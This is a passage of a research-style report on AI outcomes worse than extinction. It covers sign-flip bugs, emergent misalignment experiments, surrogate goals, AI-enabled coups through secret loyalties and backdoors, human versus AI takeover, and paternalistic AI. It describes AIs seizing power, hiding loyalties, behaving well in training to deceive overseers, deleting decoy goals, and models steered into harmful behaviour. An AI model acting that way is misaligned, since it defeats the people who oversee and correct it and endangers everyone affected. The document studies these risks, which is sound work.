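When both conditions hold, the AI eventually pushes utility below u, however low u is and however the AI optimises. How far the omitted attribute must be able to fall depends on u. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete goals can be pursued in a way that keeps returning people's utility to an acceptable level.

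Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions. As an attribute increases, the utility added by each extra unit, relative to the resources it takes, must keep falling towards zero. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed for an extra unit of any attribute must not fall close to zero.

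Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system only about the first two. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes they specify. The early rise is worrying because designers who checked the results too soon would conclude that the system was working.

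A toy example invented for this report shows how an incomplete goal could lead to something worse than extinction. Comfort a and freedom f share a budget, so a + f = 10. Comfort can't go below 0, but freedom can go down to −90, which stands for control of everything a person does. The true value of the world is √a + f, so extra comfort matters less the more of it people have. A world without people scores 0.

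| What the AI maximises | Comfort | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.25 | 9.75 | 10.25 |
| Freedom only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Comfort only | 100 | −90 | −80 |

The AI that values only comfort scores −80, far below the empty world. The AI that values only freedom also has half of the right values, yet it scores within a quarter of a point of the best result. The number of values the makers got right is therefore a poor predictor of how bad the outcome will be.

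In this case −80 is also the lowest value the budget allows, so an AI with its sign flipped would choose the same state. That wouldn't generally be true with more than two values, but indifference to one important value can sometimes do as much damage as hostility to all of them.

The negative result depends on assumptions in the toy case that aren't part of the theorem. If freedom couldn't fall below 0, the comfort-only AI would give people 10 units of comfort and no freedom, for a value of about 3.2. That would be a poor life but better than nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no zero point for extinction, so we can't use their theorem to judge whether an outcome is worse than extinction.

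The outcome also depends on which value is missing. An AI that pursued revenue with no concern for human survival might reduce the number of people to zero. It would keep people captive instead only if its goal required living people but left out something that makes their lives worth living.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is an AI that holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any progress towards its goal is a real improvement. In the toy case, this AI would do nothing once the budget was spent, because it could add comfort only by taking away freedom. The second is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the AI off. Between revisions, an AI could in the worst case still do enormous damage for a tiny gain, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. But they show that small steps towards the goal make people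 better off if the AI doesn't waste resources and the goal always covers the attributes that currently give people the most value for the resources used. The second remedy works only if people can still change the goal, and a superintelligence might not let them.

A more recent paper gives some reason to think that ordinary errors lead to extinction rather than something worse. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They measure catastrophe against two baselines. A robot acting at random will probably fall over and leave the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal will rearrange the world into something unrecognisable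 and score close to zero.

The catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues have in mind fall between these baselines. They note that an AI that maximised the opposite of people's true values would typically do far worse than one with a random goal, but they don't set out to model that failure. If pursuing a random goal roughly corresponds to extinction, then on their picture only a special kind of error would lead to something worse than extinction. Reversing the sign of the AI's goal would be one such error, and the toy case suggests that leaving out a particular value could be another.

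### The sign-flip bug of 2019

OpenAI researchers made a SignFlip error, which they reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training a language model with human judgements. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book, and people judged which continuations were the most positive and happy. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements. The researchers then trained the language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language.

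Ideally, the trained model gives a continuation y of a passage x a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ρ is the probability under the original model, r is the predicted reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fluent text stays likely, and text that people like becomes more likely.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. In effect, −r replaced r in the formula while ρ stayed the same. The human judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production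 line would have let any judge halt the training.

They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". As in SignFlip, the system had learned what people dislike and used that knowledge to produce it. Unlike Tomasik's AI, this one could only write text, had a narrow notion of badness, and could not stop anyone from correcting the error.

Participants in a forum discussion, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. One estimated a chance of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. This participant argued that such an AI would probably fail to learn at all, and that otherwise its makers would see the problem while it was still weak. Another had started at roughly one in 3,000 and lowered this about tenfold after hearing the argument. A third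 defended a figure of one in a million because the bug had already happened once at a major company.

The participant who gave the lowest estimate made an exception for an AI that is already very capable when its makers insert the goal, but doubted that anyone would build one that way. The exception looks more important than the participant assumed, because OpenAI's model could already write fluent English when the reversed training began, and language models still learn most of their general knowledge before developers train them on human preferences. With such an AI, noticing the error in time would depend on people's vigilance and on whether the AI could hide it.

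### Emergent misalignment

Training can also make a model broadly harmful without a reversed sign. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved language models, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

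Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither dataset produced the effect. The educational examples also contained insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the models something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without a good reason.

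In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of assistant inside four models whose weights are public. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that users adopt to get around a model's safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

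They then adjusted single features directly. This made well-behaved models act harmfully up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. To find out where the features came from, they searched a million web documents of the kind that models learn from. The documents most closely connected with the features contained recurring stories about villains, domination and the deliberate use of power to do harm.

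*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) interprets the effect differently. It summarises several follow-ups, including evidence that misalignment also spreads from training data other than code and that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. It objects that explanations based on internal features rely on complicated manipulations that researchers define subjectively, and instead investigates whether the spread is surprising given how the original model represents the data.

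*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers found that much of this came from a difference in response length. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly move models into misalignment and back. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect, which fits poorly with the strong control that Vetter and colleagues got from single features.

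None of these experiments is a near miss in Tomasik's sense, because the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose rather than trying to specify human values and narrowly failing. A model that gives harmful answers is also very different from one that coherently pursues the worst possible future.

The experiments suggest that a helpful model has learned how a villain behaves, and that a modest change can make it act like one. Villains in stories want to rule, deceive or hurt people, which requires living people. If a much more capable AI failed in this way, it might have a reason to keep people alive that a paperclip maximiser lacks. This is only weak evidence for Dai's clustering, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would fail in the same way.

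### Separation and the decoy

Yudkowsky based a design rule on the closeness of V and −V, which he called separation from hyperexistential risk. Under it, an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to something worse than quick death for everyone. An AI that contains V breaks this rule. To find the best future, it needs a complete account of how good or bad every future is, and that account also identifies the worst one.

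This danger can arise without a bug. Suppose another powerful agent wants something from an AI that cares about V and gives in to threats. The most effective threat is to make V as low as possible. Some threats fail, and the agent may then carry them out, so an AI that cares about people can make people a target. If the AI cared only about paperclips, the threats would be against paperclips instead.

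An obvious fix is to add a decoy by giving the AI the goal U = V + W, where W makes some meaningless event the worst possible outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Blackmailers would likewise threaten to write out the string.

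Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI has a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would produce the paper if the AI didn't care about it, so an AI trying to minimize the chance that the paper exists would leave W out of its successor. He considers choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. The makers would then have to set the weight of W so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else.

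The decoy protects against a flipped sign only if the error reverses the whole of U. If V comes from a separate reward model and the error reverses only V, the AI will minimise V and still avoid the paper.

### Surrogate goals

Other researchers have developed the decoy further as a defence against threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" a year later, and Yudkowsky arrived at his version independently, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

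In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, so the change doesn't stop extortion. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

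The details are difficult. The sphere has to be rare enough that Alice doesn't spend her life worrying about it. Bob has to believe that she really cares about it, and he mustn't threaten both the sphere and her life. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to him as threatening her life was. If it is more attractive, Alice will face more extortion, and if it is less attractive, Bob may want to punish her for changing her goals, and he would aim the punishment at her life. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this balance is hard to strike because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is.

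Baumann disagrees with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would inevitably delete the decoy. The AI could care about keeping its modified goals for their own sake, although he admits that nobody knows how to build this in. He also suggests an AI that chooses a policy for all situations in advance and sticks to it. If the best policy is to treat threats against the sphere as seriously as threats against people, this AI will do so without changing its goals.

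In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments of this kind. In one of their examples, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the owner of a business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100 instead, which costs the competitor just as much but doesn't harm the owner. The owner's AI agent should give in to both threats equally often.

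They wrote 101 scenarios with such pairs of threats and compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals to the model. The second was fine-tuning the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the ordinary ones. The third used separate steps in which the model checked for a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary threat, and answered the translation without seeing the original. The fourth used the same steps but added fine-tuning for the translation.

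Fine-tuning matched the desired responses best, with the three-step methods close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The researchers also used 1,216 situations without a threat to check whether the agents now reacted too strongly to burning money in general. In these situations, the three-step methods changed behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, so the researchers preferred the three-step approach overall.

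These are encouraging results for a narrow problem. Each agent could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. Oesterheld and colleagues expect more trouble when an agent can respond in many ways or when a threat affects third parties. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Their agents also couldn't rewrite their own goals, so the experiments don't test Yudkowsky's objection. Surrogate goals don't help with MisconfiguredMinds or the comfort-only AI either, because neither case involves a threat.

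Baumann mentions an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong for protecting against a flipped sign. Designers would choose two excellent futures and give the first a score of 1, the second a score of −1, and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of futures an AI can bring about, maximising the score leads to one excellent future, and minimising it leads to the other. But the designers would first have to describe both futures correctly, and a near miss in either description would bring back the original problem.

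### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky prefers not to build V into an AI at all, at least at first. He proposes an early AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It would have no complete account of human values and, in particular, no account of what people consider worse than death. Flipping the sign of its goal might still cause a disaster, but it wouldn't direct the AI towards torture.

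Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, leaving values out of a goal can be disastrous because the AI is free to change everything the goal doesn't mention. Yudkowsky's task AI isn't free to do that, so it resembles their AI that holds unmentioned attributes constant. They warn that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, and the safety of the task AI depends on solving that problem.

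Yudkowsky doesn't think the same separation is possible for extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if somebody removed its limits. Engineers can only try to prevent the errors that would lead to that outcome. A calculator that correctly answers 34 has a design very similar to one that would answer −34, and nobody worries about the similarity. He argues that fates worse than death are a smaller target, and that designers can stay well away from them.

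The rule counts against a popular approach to alignment, in which an AI learns the whole of human values and then serves them. An AI that can find V can also find its minimum. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might learn safely from examples if the people who label them put death and everything worse than death under the same label, "bad". But this AI would have no basis for choosing between killing people and letting them suffer forever, which should trouble anyone who accepts the strong claim.

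Training a language model appears to break the rule from the start. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including histories of torture and stories about hell. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that such writing also shapes what the models can become. Developers could try to remove this material from the training data, but a model that had never read about cruelty would be bad at recognising it, and a superintelligence could probably still work out what people dread by studying them.

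If so, no superintelligence could satisfy a strict reading of the rule, under which the AI may not even know what would be worse than death. A weaker version would allow this knowledge as long as it played no part in the AI's goals. Tomasik makes a similar distinction when he writes that an AI would surely come to understand what its makers intended, and that the question is whether it would care.

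Language models probably don't satisfy even the weaker version. If adjusting one internal feature can make a model behave harmfully 62% of the time, the knowledge is closely connected to the model's conduct. Training on human preferences may strengthen that connection, because it builds a scale with the things people most dislike at the bottom, as OpenAI's researchers found in 2019. Armstrong has suggested cutting off a utility function at a certain level to limit threats. A similar cut-off in the reward would give every outcome below that level the same score, so flipping the sign would not make an AI favour torture over paperclips. But the cut-off would not remove what the model had learned from villains before the reward training began.

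## Superintelligence that obeys a few people

Even without a near miss, an AI that does exactly what its owners want can produce a harmful success, because the owners may want to rule. Tyrants have always needed helpers, who can refuse, but a capable and obedient AI could replace those helpers.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator can't collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made this point in an April 2025 interview with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. A ruler needs many people to cooperate, so he has to care what they think, and they may remove him if somebody else would serve them better. If AI systems do nearly all the useful work in the economy and the armed forces, and always obey the person who controls them, that person can ignore everyone else.

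Davidson said that industrialisation helped democracy because countries did better with an educated and free population. AI could reverse that trend, since a country would no longer need such a population to compete.

The interview accompanied the release of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper that Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. He described three routes to power:

- In a military coup, somebody takes illegitimate control of the existing armed forces, perhaps through a hidden backdoor in their software. More than 200 coups succeeded around the world in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies.
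- With "self-built hard power", a group creates its own forces and enough economic strength to overthrow the government. New weapons have often let small forces beat large ones, but a group that quickly developed them inside one country and used them against its own government would be something new.
- In autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office.

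These routes existed long before AI, but Davidson worries that AI could greatly reduce the number of people a plotter needs, possibly to one. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to supply to each additional customer, which favours a market with few companies. Governments might merge the remaining projects for security or safety. The first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead of the rest. Inside a company, hundreds of people now work on each model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If obedient AIs replaced them, a single executive could choose the next model's values.

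The first half of this argument is still a forecast, because several large developers were competing in the autumn of 2026. The second half doesn't depend on that forecast, since an executive could take control of one company's models even if the company had rivals. The rivals' models might help others resist, though.

The executive could use this control in two ways. One is to put existing AIs to work on a plot to take power. Davidson imagined a project with enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that matches the best humans at strategy, persuasion and hacking. If the project's leader secretly diverted 1% of that computing power, he would have the equivalent of a million tireless experts to plan the plot.

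The other way is to build AIs with "secret loyalties", which appear to respect the law and the public interest but serve one person. If such an AI does the research that produces later models, it can pass the loyalty on to them. Those models might then be used in the government, the army and people's daily lives, where they would look for chances to help that person. Davidson thought this was technically feasible, but he described it as a threat to prepare for and didn't claim anyone had done it.

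The interview assumed that developers have largely solved the alignment problem, at least in the sense that AIs do what their controllers ask. If a plotter were wrong about this, his attempted takeover could make it easy for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves, because he would have to give the AIs real power and couldn't easily use people to watch them.

### Institutional safeguards

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

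Most of these proposals try to restore the old dependence on other people's cooperation. If an army's drones run on models from three separate companies, for example, a backdoor in one company's models still leaves two-thirds of the drones able to refuse an illegal order. This works only if the companies are independent. If they all trained their models with the same compromised AI, every drone could have the same backdoor.

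Sharing access to a powerful system is risky because each additional user might misuse it. But outsiders don't need unrestricted use. A legislature or court could use an AI as capable as the executive's to check the executive's plans, without being able to use it to design weapons.

Audits are probably the weakest of the safeguards when the suspect runs the company. Auditors need access to the model and its training records, both of which the suspect may control. They also need a reliable way to find a loyalty that a very capable AI is trying to hide.

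### What the owners would want

A coup determines who rules but not how they treat people. Participants in a discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued about how such rulers would behave. One critic objected that Bostrom had left out servitude. The critic expected it to come from powerful people who align AI to themselves and then dominate everyone else.

Someone had suggested to the critic that, because people are at least slightly altruistic, some of the powerful would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. The critic replied that people have other urges too, and asked why most of the powerless would end up in a preserve rather than under someone crueller, but nobody had answered.

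Another participant pointed out that the masters of the past wanted labour. Once machines are better than people at everything, nobody has an economic reason to keep servants. The result would depend on whether the machines' owners are sadistic or only selfish. Selfish owners might help the poor as long as it cost them almost nothing, and a superintelligence could make most help very cheap. This participant imagined the head of an AI company as a god-emperor who gives everyone eternal life in luxury and brainwashes them into feeling grateful. The participant thought this wasn't ideal but was arguably far better than the world as it is.

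The critic thought this missed the motive that matters, the wish to feel socially dominant. Kings didn't need their subjects to say "Your Majesty" for any practical purpose. An owner with absolute power might make people act out a war, alter their minds so that they behave like devoted servants, breed them selectively, or sell them to another owner. The critic admitted having no specific scenario in mind but was convinced that absolute power over others would turn out badly.

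A third participant replied that when robots can provide plenty for everyone, an owner who wants others to be poor has to make them poor on purpose. That is close to wanting to hurt them, and it is less clear how many powerful people want that. This participant thought nobody could predict the outcome, because it would depend heavily on what the particular people in charge were like.

The economic argument does remove the most familiar reason for slavery, but it also removes an owner's reason to keep his slaves healthy, or to keep most people at all. Someone who wants to feel dominant may need only a court of a few thousand people. Everyone else could face anything from generous neglect to death, depending on how much he cares about them.

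Even a small chance of cruelty can make rule by a person of unknown character worse than extinction on average. Under the same break-even rule as for SignFlip, if a cruel ruler's world is ten times as bad as a kind ruler's is good, this happens once the chance of cruelty passes about 9%. The god-emperor's utopia would count as a success in this kind of calculation, but not on a rights-based view, because he has altered people's minds to make them approve of him.

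### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

An owner who seizes the world may be better or worse than an AI that seizes it for itself. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) suggests that the owner might be worse, but Forethought labels the text a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human, before considering any seizure of power. People fall well short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and individuals still learn that they can benefit from behaving badly when unobserved. Developers, by contrast, reward AIs for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor their behaviour much more closely than society can monitor people's. Davidson found the models of early 2025 kinder and more patient than most humans, and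 he expects future AIs to have better values on average too.

He thinks it is risky to project this forward, because developers increasingly train AIs on long tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards finishing the job and has little to do with kindness. Developers might also accidentally reward very capable AIs for tricking them. An AI shaped mainly by such training could fill the future with things of little value to people.

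The next step is to compare only the humans and AIs that would take over. This comparison depends on how widely values vary. We know roughly what people want, including the few who want awful things, but an AI's values could be almost anything. A wider spread means more extreme cases at the bottom, which can reverse the ranking. This table illustrates the effect with invented scores for the quality of values, assuming that any human or AI scoring below −2 seizes power.

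| | Average score | Standard deviation (spread) | Average score of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |

The AIs are better on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do.

Davidson offers a similar picture but then partly qualifies it. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom, since an agent with excellent goals might take over to achieve them. For an AI, the relevant trait is corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it. A takeover is strong evidence that training for corrigibility failed, but only moderate evidence that training for good values failed. If the two failures were completely unrelated, the AIs that took over would keep their average score of 1 in the table, and the original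 ranking would be restored.

He also doubts that an AI would care about things that people find incomprehensible, because he thinks humans and AIs divide the world into much the same broad concepts. Even so, he concludes that knowing an AI has taken over should make us more worried about its values.

The same test counts against humans, because someone who seizes power for himself and a small group is likely to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Some people are cruel only to get what they want and might behave better once they had everything, but others are sadistic or want revenge. Davidson thinks sadism and vengefulness are less likely in an AI, since one with alien goals gains nothing from cruelty for its own sake and developers will try not to reward such behaviour.

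This part of the comparison is the most relevant to outcomes worse than extinction. It looks less certain than it did in January 2025 because of later experiments on emergent misalignment. An AI that took over with a villain's persona might share the worst human motives.

Davidson's last consideration is competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely intelligent, so it should avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, for instance in handling threats. He calls this "a very big deal", but concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice would do equally well. The human in this comparison has a superintelligence that obeys him, so an AI ruler would have an advantage only to the extent that he ignored the advice of his own AI.

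Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

### The case for preferring a human ruler

Some commenters on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, argue for the opposite ranking. One reader thought, with considerable uncertainty, that the note's arguments favour human takeover on average, and recalled that several people had considered the question before and reached the same view.

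The spread of possible values is central to their case. Human values vary within a range that we know something about, and most people want friendship, pleasure and happiness. One commenter argued that training often gives AIs goals quite different from the intended ones, that these goals may make no sense to humans, and that many of them would lead to human extinction. Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, because people want love, admiration or submission from others, and all of these require other people to exist.

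An opponent answered that no human has ever held unlimited power, so we have little evidence about what one would do with it. Conquerors looked after their allies because they needed them. Hitler needed his inner circle, and if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The opponent also expected AIs to become better company than humans in every respect, so a dictator would have little reason to keep people around for company.

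Other commenters attacked Davidson's starting point. They argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI will behave well during training whatever its goals are, because good behaviour earns the reward, so we can infer little from its kindness in training about what it would do with absolute power. They thought an AI that takes over will probably be fairly nice if alignment is easy, and probably won't be if alignment is hard. On this view, the dispute is mainly about how hard alignment is, and Davidson's account of evolution and training can't settle that.

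Another commenter expected a human ruler's cruelty to stay local, since even a terrible dictator rarely has strong feelings about what happens in other galaxies. On this view, most of the universe might turn out well. Someone replied that a ruler who wants to live as long as physics allows would have a reason to claim those galaxies for their energy and no reason to let anyone else live there.

Several people also thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because a human can die or change his mind. Others replied that such a ruler would ask his superintelligence how to become immortal and secure, which could make his rule permanent.

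Much of this disagreement comes from treating extinction as the worst outcome. A human ruler will probably keep some people alive, which makes both good outcomes and harmful successes more likely. If the strong claim is true, this counts against him as well as for him. One commenter wrote that extinction by AI can be preferable to the rule of someone willing to inflict severe suffering. Whether the good outcomes outweigh the harmful successes depends on what proportion of rulers would be cruel and how bad their rule would be, and neither side can measure these.

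### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the same work often doesn't reduce both dangers. If it did, the comparison would matter less. They consider AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and they see a risk of catastrophe whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while the people an aligned AI obeys may use it to dominate everyone else, which would be very hard with an AI that ignored their instructions.

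Some philosophers doubt the first half of this dilemma. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any misaligned AI will seek it. Sharadin objects that moderate power may serve an AI as well as extreme power, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to people. Many useful goals also have no natural stopping point. "Maximise pleasure", for example, always leaves more to do, unlike "have fun tonight".

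Others expect that an AI will follow a collection of habits reinforced by training rather than consistently pursue a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training selects habits because they are useful, and seeking power may be one of them. An AI that can do every kind of intellectual work will also be able to plan, so it can discover for itself that power is useful. They compare the situation to the arrival of superintelligent aliens who may or may not be friendly, and argue that nobody should feel safe even if every theory about the aliens' behaviour were wrong. They consider the argument credible but say it still needs extensive evidence.

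The philosopher Simon Friederich gives a simple version of the dilemma's second half. A fully aligned AI does what its operators want, and some operators want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that serves one group may disregard the interests of anyone outside it, but the group could include every being whose interests matter morally. So alignment doesn't by definition lead to misuse.

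It also matters whether the AI's goals change when its operators change their minds. An AI with "dynamic" alignment updates its goals to match, which suits a dictator whose plans take years and keep changing. An AI with "static" alignment keeps its original goals, which makes it harder to misuse, but it may become misaligned as people's wishes change.

They argue that the definition offers little protection in practice, because the people who develop alignment techniques can't control how others use them.

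| Technique or property | What it is meant to do | How it affects misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Train a model to give the answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Makes the model more useful to malicious users, and lets designers train in different preferences |
| Representation engineering | Change a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power | Works in the opposite direction too, and can make a model dishonest |
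| Corrigibility | Let people correct the AI's goals | Lets whoever controls the AI give it new goals |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Makes misuse harder, but could preserve badly chosen goals |

Alignment does not reliably prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. The 2022 paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced a method in which a model supplies much of the feedback that people would otherwise give, and acknowledged that the method could make it easier to train pernicious systems.

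The danger depends on how much access people have to the model. Anyone who can use it can try a clever prompt, but retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires direct access to the model itself. The designers have all of this, as does anyone who steals the model or downloads one whose weights are public. Designers can also act under orders from a company or a dictator. An AI with a strong goal of resisting misuse might refuse them, but few customers want an assistant that decides when to disobey, and corrigibility makes an AI less likely to refuse.

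The evidence that such misuse would be catastrophic is thinner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to people's plans for a biological attack, though they also cite later documents from AI companies that suggest newer models may help more. These examples concern users with harmful aims, and no experiment covers the case that matters most for tyranny, in which an AI's designers take over. The argument there is that people who can shape an AI's goals can shape them for their own benefit. This is hard to dispute but gives no estimate of how much any particular technique raises the risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that their conclusion is speculative.

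The paper says alignment may be worth pursuing even if it makes misuse more likely. It suggests more research on robustness and on AI control, meaning methods that keep an AI in check even when it tries to subvert them. Most of the measures it finds that reduce either misalignment or misuse without worsening the other involve governance. Slowing a race between companies or states, for instance, gives everyone more time to be careful. Independent assessments before release and legal liability for harm may also help with both. Publishing model weights is harder to judge, because it spreads power more widely but gives more people the chance to misuse the models.

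### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary. Each company agrees to four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement.

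The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The named areas don't include secret loyalties or seizures of power, although the word "like" leaves room for a company to add them.

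The standard that the auditors apply has a larger gap. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't specify whose intentions count. If a chief executive has made an AI secretly loyal to himself, the AI is behaving as he intends. A good auditor might still find and report the loyalty, but would have to be looking for it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, the four layers cover what companies do with their models. They don't limit a government that replaces its own soldiers and officials with obedient AI. The principles for government use in *AI-Enabled Coups* address that danger.

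The board committee is the part of the accord most relevant to a private seizure of power, because it can receive reports about the chief executive from people who don't work for him. The protection it gives will depend on who chooses its members and whether they can remove him while he still needs the company's staff.

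## Superintelligence that overrides people for their own good

A ruler with obedient machines may harm people out of selfishness, but an AI could also coerce people because it puts their interests first. When parents or doctors overrule someone for that person's own good, philosophers call it paternalism. A superintelligence could do this to everyone at once, and its predictions would be much better than any parent's.

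### Happiness by the shortest route

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI meeting its stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his first example, the goal is to make people smile, so the AI paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It might meet that goal even better by copying people into software and replaying one minute of bliss for ever.

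Each new prohibition still leaves the AI another shortcut. It is hard to arrange a world that suits everyone, so an AI whose only goal is people's happiness has a reason to alter the people instead. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a similar case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an AI rewires people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars".

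In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the difficulty by supposing that human values are a function U with 245 components, U₁ to U₂₄₅. Programmers who gave an AI ten moral principles might capture rough versions of the first ten components. The AI would then disregard the other 235, and could keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. This is the same mistake as in the theorem on omitted values, with people's welfare included and their freedom left out.

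Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen often, because makers careless enough to give an AI ten principles would probably also get the engineering wrong, and the AI would kill everyone. People would end up as contented captives only if the makers solved the hard technical problem and then chose a bad goal.

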